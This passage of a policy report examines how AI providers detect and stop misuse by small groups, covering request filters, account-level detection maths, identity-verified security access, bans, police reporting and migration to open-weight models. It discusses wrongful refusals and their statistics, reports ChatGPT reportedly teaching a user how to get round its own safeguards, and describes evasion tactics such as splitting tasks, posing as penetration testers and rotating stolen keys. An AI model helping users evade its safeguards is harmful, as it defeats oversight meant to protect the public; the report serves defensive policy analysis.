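Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for "harmful manipulation". Its "Critical Capability Levels" mark the point where a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In April 2026, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear before that point, including risks from weapons.

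Google's manipulation category comes closest to covering propaganda. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the 2025 version, which covered models that someone could use to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" where the stakes are high. A small agency filling unread news sites would probably fall far short of that standard.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. According to The Decoder, the company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, and OpenAI says persuasion doesn't qualify. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He agrees that society has to deal with many of the problems persuasion causes, but argues that OpenAI should still study it.

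Most documented misuse by small groups, including fake news sites, romance scams and phone surveillance, falls outside these thresholds. Even the rocket software that the cell in Yemen wrote with Claude falls outside Anthropic's threshold for people with basic training, which covers only chemical and biological weapons. Providers still forbid much of this activity in their ordinary usage rules, but they don't promise equally strong protection against it.

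A provider can also add strict filters without waiting for a threshold. After studying the accounts it had closed for hacking, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the riskiest behaviour. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now automatically blocks requests to its most capable models for clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

### What wrongful refusals cost

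Most refusals by even a very accurate filter affect legitimate users, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day and refuses 50,000 (0.05%) of them. If 1,000 requests are dangerous and the filter stops 950 of those, the other 49,050 refusals (98%) affect legitimate users.

These refusals won't be spread evenly across subjects. If biology accounts for 1% of exchanges but all of the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that 5% of biology exchanges are refused. Filters with a low overall refusal rate can therefore still be a serious nuisance for people who work on the subjects they cover.

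The main objection to strict filters is that they also block people with legitimate needs. A security team may need to write attack code to prove that a flaw is real, a biologist has to understand how diseases spread, and a journalist may need a translation of a terrorist manual. If a model refuses them, they lose time or have to use a worse tool. Some attackers will get help anyway, and then the filter slows legitimate users without protecting anyone.

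The usual reply is that providers can make filters narrow and grant exceptions. Sharma and colleagues included permitted subjects in their constitution to reduce wrongful refusals. Anthropic's policy exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and Guru and colleagues say defenders can get access to riskier dual-use cyber work through a verification programme.

This reply is most convincing for chemical and biological weapons. Few people need detailed help making them, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to protect without hindering useful work. The reply is less convincing for hacking, where attackers and defenders often need the same code. A small security firm may also find it harder than a large one to prove its good intentions.

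Narrow filters and exceptions would hardly help with translation, editing and everyday programming. Nearly everyone who asks for these things is legitimate, so a provider would have to verify almost all its customers to stop a few criminals. To catch the fraud crew, it needs evidence beyond the single request, such as the other messages on the account or what the crew did with the answer.

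## How can providers find and stop the groups behind the accounts?

When a provider can't tell a fraud crew's request from a letting agent's, it can still look at what else the sender does. It can compare sessions, link accounts that share instructions or equipment, and check who its customers are. These methods can expose groups that no filter on single requests would catch, but they require the provider to know more about everyone who uses its models.

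### How reuse gives a group away

A good prompt is valuable to an organisation because every member can copy it, but copying makes the group easier to find. If a fraud crew pastes the same 2,000-token instruction into 30 accounts, software that compares the opening text of each session can link all 30, even if every message from those accounts looks harmless. The crew could write a different instruction for each account, but then it would have to test 30 prompts instead of one.

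Groups also tend to keep regular hours, request the same unusual format or batch size, and connect through the same servers. Anthropic calls such patterns "behavioral signatures". After an investigation, it builds detectors for these signatures to recognise a group that returns under another name.

LKM, a small agency, could run 70 news sites because it controlled them centrally. The sites looked like independent newsrooms, but central control also helped investigators link them. The agency had registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together, so Anthropic could trace them to a single Claude account. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

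Shared equipment can connect accounts even when their conversations have little in common. Anthropic found the same VPN exit, a computer that hides users' location, in two cases of Chinese security bodies monitoring dissidents. It also found that logins to one reseller's account came from equipment used by a network of accounts it had already banned.

No single link is proof, because thousands of honest customers may use the same VPN or download the same public instruction folder. Several links together are much stronger evidence. For example, if one in 100 honest accounts shares a VPN exit with a banned group, one in 1,000 uses the same output format as the group, and the two traits are unrelated, only about one in 100,000 honest accounts will have both.

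### Why accounts are easier to judge than requests

An example with invented numbers shows why providers gain from judging whole accounts rather than single requests. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. Staff would need more than 800 hours to check them all at five minutes each.

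Now suppose these requests come from 200,000 accounts that send 50 each. One account in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 20, and each of these sends five harmful requests. The provider investigates an account only if at least three of its requests raise flags. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that an innocent account reaches three flags is:

P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − [0.999⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.001² × 0.999⁴⁸] ≈ 0.000019

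The provider wrongly flags about one innocent account in 50,000, or roughly four in total. The detector will almost certainly catch at least three of the five harmful requests from each malicious account, so the provider finds all 20. About 84% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

The calculation fails if the detector keeps making the same mistake about the same person. Suppose 200 of the accounts belong to security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their requests. About 89% of these researchers will get at least three flags. The detector's overall error rate can still be 0.1% if it makes slightly fewer mistakes about everyone else.

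| What the provider judges | Harmful cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Accounts, with independent errors | 20 | About 4 | 84% |
| Accounts, including 200 security researchers | 20 | About 181 | 10% |

Waiting for more flags would make matters worse. If the provider required six instead of three, it would miss nearly all the malicious accounts, which send only five harmful requests each, but still flag about 38% of the researchers. The number of flags doesn't show whether someone has permission to test a system, so the provider has to find that out some other way.

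A fixed threshold for the number of flags is also unfair to customers who send many requests. At the original error rate, an honest company that sends 5,000 requests should expect five false flags and has about a seven-in-eight chance of getting at least three. The provider therefore has to consider the rate of flags as well as the number.

Malicious groups can also stay below the three-flag limit by spreading their requests across accounts. If a group sends one harmful request from each of five accounts, it passes the limit only if the provider links the accounts and adds up their flags. But if the accounts belong to a reseller, a provider that does this may blame honest customers for what a stranger did.

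Some groups in Anthropic's report divided their work this way. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance tools, but the safeguards worked less well when the developer split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. A procurement manager in Moscow, trying to get round European export controls, asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request looked mundane, and the purpose became clear only from the account's activity as a whole.

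### From a flag to a ban

Providers can make throwaway accounts less useful by limiting what new customers can do. If a new account may send only 100 requests a day, a group that needs 5,000 must run 50 accounts at once, which costs more and gives the provider more links between accounts to find. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts shows that a determined person may still do that work. The limit would also restrict new businesses with honest customers.

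An identity check makes a banned account harder to replace, because the user needs another person's documents as well as another email address. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the user to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user needs a physical government photo ID and a device with a camera.

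Before banning an account, a provider may need to examine its conversations, many of which could be private and innocent. It can reduce the intrusion by using software to remove names and summarise patterns of use, and letting staff read the original messages only when the summary gives them a good reason. But a ban based only on a summary is risky, because the summary can leave out the one sentence that explains an alarming request.

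Human investigators can then work out who is behind the activity and whether it is harmful. Anthropic searched 30 days of use linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. Banning every account with a suspicious affiliation would therefore have stopped mostly ordinary research.

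Investigators also try to identify the whole organisation, because a group that loses one account can continue with the others. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. Attribution takes longer, and the group can keep working in the meantime.

### Warning victims and other companies

A ban protects only the provider's own service, so the provider may also need to warn others. After finding the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic contacted victims, government authorities and other companies. A victim who learns about a break-in early can reset stolen passwords before the thieves use them again.

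Other companies often have evidence that the provider lacks. Anthropic found the Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI told it about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service. In the dating app case, Anthropic shared its findings with Apple, Google and the companies whose models did other parts of the work.

Much of this sharing depends on one company deciding to contact another. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, proposes a permanent system for sharing information about terrorist misuse of AI. Companies and governments would send in reports, analysts would check them, and members would receive the results. The technology industry's counter-terrorism forum, GIFCT, already shares a database of digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. But a newly generated image can have a new fingerprint, and the database isn't designed to record how someone misused a model. Heath's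 system would also share patterns of misuse and of attempts to get past safeguards.

Governments may also have intelligence about a group that companies lack. The national security publication War on the Rocks argues for permanent structures for governments and AI developers to share such information.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a security researcher as a criminal and five others copy the label, the researcher may lose access to every leading model at once. A shared warning should therefore include the evidence, the sender's level of certainty and an expiry date. Companies can often share technical details, such as a malicious web address, without passing on private conversations.

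### Verified access for security work

Security researchers need a way to show that their work is legitimate before they are flagged too many times. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find flaws in "my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker.

Providers can't rely on what users say about who they are. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. They got past the models' safeguards by claiming to be penetration testers, people whom organisations hire to find weaknesses in their systems.

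Anthropic's classifiers block fewer requests from users approved through its *Cyber Verification Program*. To be approved, applicants must describe their security work, prove their identity and confirm that they meet certain security standards. Users without approval can still use the ordinary models to review code or find flaws in their own software, but requests to analyse malware or test whether an attack works may be blocked.

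The programme has three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for the first. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in the highest level. Anthropic may refuse applicants whose identity it can't confirm or whose work isn't mainly defensive, and it is more cautious about those who mostly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

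Anthropic continues to monitor members after approving them. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access. They also need separate permission to use that access for their own customers' security work. Without such a rule, one approved company could resell access to many unapproved ones.

OpenAI's equivalent, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and is open only to organisations. OpenAI says that approval doesn't remove every safeguard and that approved users must turn on the reduced restrictions for the work that needs them.

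In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares verified access to the checks banks make on their customers. A bank confirms who opens an account, learns what normal activity looks like and watches risky customers more closely. Verified access may share a weakness with these checks, since criminals still open bank accounts through other people.

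In the earlier example, if 90% of the 178 researchers joined a verification programme and the provider judged their work separately, about 18 would remain among the flagged accounts. The malicious share of those accounts would then rise from 10% to roughly half. The benefit depends on approval being much easier for honest researchers to get than for attackers.

### Keeping the strongest models from most customers

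Providers can also restrict who has access to a model. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, but all three levels of its verification programme include Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, only to Daybreak Red organisations that receive separate approval.

A restriction like this works even against a group skilled at prompting, because the group cannot send its prompts. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the report covers selected cases and the models were new and had stronger safeguards.

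Attackers also target restricted models. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It never reached the model, but it stole keys for other models from a company that tested AI systems. Each outside company that a provider trusts with a restricted model gives attackers another place to try.

The main drawback is for defenders who don't qualify. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue still faces the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI reduces them only for Red members. A hospital's two-person security team may need a strong model more than a large bank does, but have less time to apply and meet the security requirements.

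### How banned groups come back

A ban may stop a group for only a few days. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that let virologists use Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and worked with partners to take down the platform's relay network. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions registered to new identities.

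Bans still help because they interrupt a group's work and force it to spend time and money on new accounts. If a group loses two working days to each ban, a ban once a year barely affects it, but a ban every week takes away two days out of five. Recognising a returning group quickly may therefore matter more than banning it the first time.

Stolen keys create a different problem, because the person misusing the account isn't the customer. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties rotated stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Banning the owner would punish the victim and might shut down a company's service. It is better to cancel the key, warn the owner and investigate before blaming anyone.

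Keys that expire quickly also limit the damage from theft. Members at Anthropic's Defense level must stop using ordinary keys by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire after seven days. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have cut them off within a week unless they stole another. OpenAI requires individual members to have a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

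Criminals can get round identity checks too. The group that attacked the 30 AI companies also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks, then took over their verified sessions on other online services. A check at sign-up shows that a real person was present, but not who will use the account later, so providers still have to watch for sudden changes in how a verified customer behaves.

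### Honest users without the right documents

Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic rejects student cards, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs. These rules make forgery harder, but a refugee with temporary papers or someone waiting for a new passport may have no other ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions.

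Even people with valid documents can have trouble. OpenAI lists blurry photographs and technical faults among the common reasons an organisation's verification fails. One applicant, in the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, described passing the check by OpenAI's identity contractor but still not getting access. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff reportedly couldn't find out what was wrong. Forum complaints don't show how often this happens, and OpenAI may have had another reason to refuse, but cases like this are why applicants need an explanation and a way to appeal.

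The checks also create sensitive records. The contractor Persona, not Anthropic, stores a Claude user's ID and selfie, and Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them. A journalist investigating a government may reasonably hesitate to link a passport to months of conversations. A system that treats refusing the check as evidence of misuse would wrongly flag that journalist as suspicious.

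Keeping conversations for review creates a similar conflict. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store what they send. This protects medical records and trade secrets, but the platform for virologists used it to hide its customers' work. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control, so that Anthropic has to hold less of it. Anthropic would still need a way to examine the evidence after an alarm.

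A reasonable compromise is for providers to ask for more proof only as the possible harm rises. The housing charity shouldn't have to show a passport to get its leaflet on deposits summarised, while a company that wants a model to attack live systems should expect a detailed check. Like exceptions to filters, this would do little to stop fraud and propaganda.

### When should a provider tell the police?

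A ban removes someone's access to a model but doesn't warn anyone the person may intend to hurt. This became a political issue in Canada after a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned an earlier account belonging to the shooter. Strickland (2026), in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, reports that the provincial government planned to sue the company for not notifying the police.

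The pressure grew in September, when an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations. The journalist found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get round its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, CTV News, 2026). The province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the criminal law to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In October, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), also from The Canadian Press, the company challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

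The argument for telling the police is strongest when the provider may be the only one that knows about a threat. But reporting every alarming conversation would produce many false reports. Suppose 10,000 users a year write something violent enough to get banned, and ten of them are planning an attack. If the provider reported them all, the police would receive 1,000 reports for every real plot, and 9,990 people who weren't planning an attack could face an investigation. Some would be novelists, and others people in distress who might stop asking for help.

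A provider can narrow the list of accounts by looking for a named target, a date, access to weapons or signs of preparation. It should also review anyone who returns after a ban and continues the same plan. A trained person should make the decision, and should require less evidence when an attack seems close, because it could happen before they are certain.

When misuse is organised, the provider also has to decide which authority to tell. Police in one country may be able to act against a scam centre in another, but local police are no help when the group works for the local security service, as the consultant in Mali did. Naming suspects can also put them in danger, which is why Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biological cases.

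Warning signs look clearer after an attack than they did before. Judging OpenAI's decision fairly would require considering how many other accounts looked equally alarming at the time but belonged to users who did not go on to carry out an attack.

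## Do safeguards help if a group can switch to another model?

A group that one provider has refused or banned can try a less strict provider, or download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. If switching is easy, one company's safeguards mostly change which model the group uses. How much they reduce misuse depends on how good the next-best model is and how hard it is to switch.

### Groups that have switched

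One of the attackers whose logs Biasini describes gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored one, which did the task without refusing. Most of the others did not need to switch. Refusals matter even less to a group that can run a model without safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, two models that outsiders had stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

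*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, published by the security company ReliaQuest in June 2026, describes criminals who were tired of mainstream chatbots. One Russian-speaking user complained that GPT models became more censored with each update and had been unusable for a long time. ReliaQuest found that forum users increasingly preferred uncensored open-weight models. They knew these models were less capable, but valued their predictability, their privacy and the fact that no provider could cut off a session.

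Others wanted to keep the stronger models and looked for accounts in the verification programmes meant for security researchers. One seller advertised such accounts for $140 and later raised the price to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the seller had any accounts.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* found less movement a few months earlier. Forum users of all skill levels were interested in running their own models, but they expected to pay $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. A seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Many users instead compared commercial providers to find a less restrictive one.

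Open-weight models improved between the two reports, which may explain part of the difference, but neither report gives a count of the criminals who switched. ThreatDown, another security company, counted more than 6,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 whose labels implied that they no longer refused requests. These models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. That figure can include downloads by researchers, hobbyists and novelists, as well as repeated automatic downloads, so it is a poor guide to how many criminals use the models.

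Some groups may leave a mainstream provider to avoid being monitored, even if it has never refused their requests. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google's John Hultquist asking whether someone planning a complex attack would want to work "in a place where you could potentially be observed". Close monitoring may therefore drive away the most careful groups, and misuse could appear to fall in providers' reports when it has only moved to models those providers can't monitor.

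### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one on a general index of ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

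The gap is wider for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks, but only one almost seven months old on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3.

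These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions were private. A developer can tune a model to do well on a public test, even unintentionally.

A poor group also may not be able to run the best open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best models that fit on different hardware, using an index on which leading models score around 60. The best model for a single server was ten points below the top, and the best for a single graphics processor (GPU) was 23 points below.

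An older model may still be good enough. Lawfare discusses an attacker of doubtful skill who succeeded with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues, without testing it, that a model running on the attacker's own computer could now provide the same automation. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* tested popular uncensored models, and none produced a ready-to-use hacking tool. The best scripts were well structured but had broken parts, which an experienced programmer could repair and a beginner probably couldn't. Last year's model is more than adequate for simpler tasks such as translation or writing a polite email about a deposit.

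### What a strong open model costs to run

*Self-Hosting Guide* (Narahari, 2026) gives prices for running three Chinese open-weight models on rented hardware. The guide comes from Akash, a marketplace for computing power, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The last column gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability.

| Model | Rented hardware | Cost per hour | Cost per month, running constantly | Index score |
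|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2 H200 GPUs | $7.70 | $5,621 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 H200 GPUs | $30.80 | $22,484 | 51 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 GPUs | $66.48 | $48,530 | 57 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs the same hardware as Kimi K3, and rental prices vary a good deal. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $9.32 an hour for one B300 in November 2026, or about $75 for eight. In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, Dugan (2026) found a reserved server with different processors for about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month. A group that rents by the hour can pay much less by working in bursts. For example, forty hours of GLM-5.2 would cost about $1,230.

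Buying access from a company that already hosts the model is far cheaper. Dugan estimates that a heavy user generating 50 million tokens a month would pay at most $750 for hosted access to Kimi K3, about a fortieth of the cost of renting the server. Switching models can even save money. One 100-million-token run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

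A company that hosts open models can set rules and close accounts. Unless it chooses not to keep records, it can also look for misuse much as a closed provider does. A group that wants both a strong model and secrecy has to pay for a server and run the model itself.

Small jobs are the exception. Narahari reports that a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash runs at about 11 tokens a second on one consumer GPU, if the computer has enough ordinary memory. At that speed, generating 500 messages of 200 tokens each would take about two and a half hours.

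Running a model also takes skill. In Mozilla's survey of professional developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about the challenges of using open models, 27% of developers named the cost of computing and 23% the difficulty of deployment. A group with no engineer would probably struggle more than these professionals, although using a hosted model avoids most of the work. Every group that switches must also retest its prompts.

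### When a safeguard deters, delays or does nothing

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* describes potential attackers as spread along a curve by their net gain from misusing a model. When misuse takes fewer resources, the whole curve shifts and more of them find it worthwhile. A safeguard shifts the curve back, but it changes the decision only for groups whose net gain was close to zero.

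Suppose a provider bans three groups, each of which had planned to work for another six months. A group that kept its model would make v dollars a month after costs, or 6v in total. If it switches, it loses d months to moving and testing, pays a one-off cost S, and then makes v′ a month with the new model:

net benefit after switching = (6 − d) × v′ − S

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the groups would make nothing without a model.

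| Group | v | v′ | d | S | Total without the ban | Total after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud crew that needs short messages | $2,000 | $1,950 | 0.1 | $100 | $12,000 | $11,405 |
| Skilled extortion crew that runs agents | $5,000 | $3,000 | 1 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $11,000 |
| Beginners who rely on the best model | $2,000 | $500 | 1 | $4,000 | $12,000 | −$1,500 |

The ban does almost nothing to the fraud crew, which loses about 5% of its income. The extortion crew loses a month and nearly two-thirds of its profit, but carries on. The beginners would lose money by switching, so the ban deters them.

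It may not deter them for long. If an open-weight model as good as the one they lost comes out six months later, v′ rises to $2,000 and the same switch earns them $6,000. A safeguard on a closed model deters groups like this for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

AISI describes that time as a chance for defenders to prepare, for example by using the strongest closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar models. The delay helps much less against romance scams, because they exploit loneliness, which defenders can't fix the way they fix software.

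ReliaQuest also argues that safeguards don't have to be perfect, because pushing criminals onto weaker or less reliable models makes their work worse. The example supports this for difficult tasks, but much less for easy ones, which make up a large part of what small groups do. Money is also a poor measure of what deters extremists and hacktivists, who may accept a loss that would stop a criminal business. They still need time and skill, and a beginner with strong convictions may find it as hard to set up a server as any other beginner would.

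### What developers can do before release

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor everyone who uses the model, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI calls this loss permanent. People with the parameters can often undo the model's refusal training, and others can copy and share the result. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it.

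Developers therefore have to do most of the useful work before release. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals doesn't reveal much. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning* also mentions early research on removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model and on making a model hard to retrain for a particular harmful task. In 2023, these methods were far from reliable.

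A developer can also try to strip its own model's safeguards and then measure what the model can do, because a malicious group would use that version. If the result is too dangerous, the developer can keep the parameters private. It can also offer the model through its own service first, so that outside testers and its own staff have time to find problems while it can still withdraw access.

Licences give developers a little control over a model after release. Moonshot's licence requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before hosting Kimi K3. Moonshot hasn't published the terms, but such an agreement could require hosts to look for misuse. Criminals would ignore a licence, but large hosting companies have a reason to comply because they have a business to protect.

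### Why the weakest provider matters

In the worked example, v′ is whatever the group can make with the best model still available to it. Strengthening already strong safeguards barely changes v′ if a comparable model from another provider is easy to misuse. FAR.AI, for example, found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5. A group that could manage with Grok would be little affected if Claude became ten times harder to jailbreak, but its costs would rise considerably if Grok's safeguards matched Claude's.

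The main argument for common rules is that providers have less reason to pay for strict safeguards, and to annoy honest customers with them, if malicious customers simply move to a competitor. Sharing information also helps, because if the next provider can recognise a banned group, the group has to keep repeating the work of switching.

### What the rules ask today

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they release the weights openly. The Act lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026.

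The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model.

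The code is broader than most companies' own safety thresholds because it includes manipulation, but that category concerns large populations and high-stakes decisions. It probably would not cover a network of fake news sites with few readers or a group that steals tenants' deposits.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it lets companies choose their own safeguards.

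SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The hacktivist who attacked 42 European organisations caused serious harm, but that case and all the fraud and propaganda cases fell far below this threshold.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, covers a wider range of harm but can't compel anyone to follow its advice. It published draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024 and revised the draft in January 2025. The guidance advises developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk before release, protect the model from theft and respond to misuse. It also recommends assessing uplift by comparing a model's risk with that of tools people already have, and gives advice to other companies in the supply chain. NIST's concerns include weapons,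 cyber attacks, and sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented.

None of these laws and guidelines requires a provider to stop everyday fraud or small propaganda campaigns. Other laws make much of that conduct illegal for the people who do it, but the provider's duty to prevent it comes mainly from its own policies.

### The case against stricter rules

Open-weight models are especially useful to small honest organisations. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. The housing charity could run a model in its own office, so tenants' eviction papers would never reach an AI company. The model also wouldn't change or disappear without warning.

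Researchers need open-weight models to study how models work and make them safer. Defenders use them too, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face did so while fending off a break-in. Strict rules could also strengthen the largest companies, since a start-up might have to spend its whole budget on a legal team that would be a negligible expense for a large company.

Mozilla, which supports open models, says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases would have done little to stop misuse, because the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. Malicious groups could have kept using Chinese models such as Kimi, while honest organisations that need an American supplier for legal or security reasons would have lost their best option.

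These arguments are much weaker for a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, because one release could do enormous harm and nobody could reverse it. They are strongest for the small and medium-sized models that charities, schools and local broadcasters can afford to run. A rule that applied only to models above a high threshold of dangerous capability would not restrict these smaller models. It would not stop the fraud crew either, since a small model can already write everything the crew needs.
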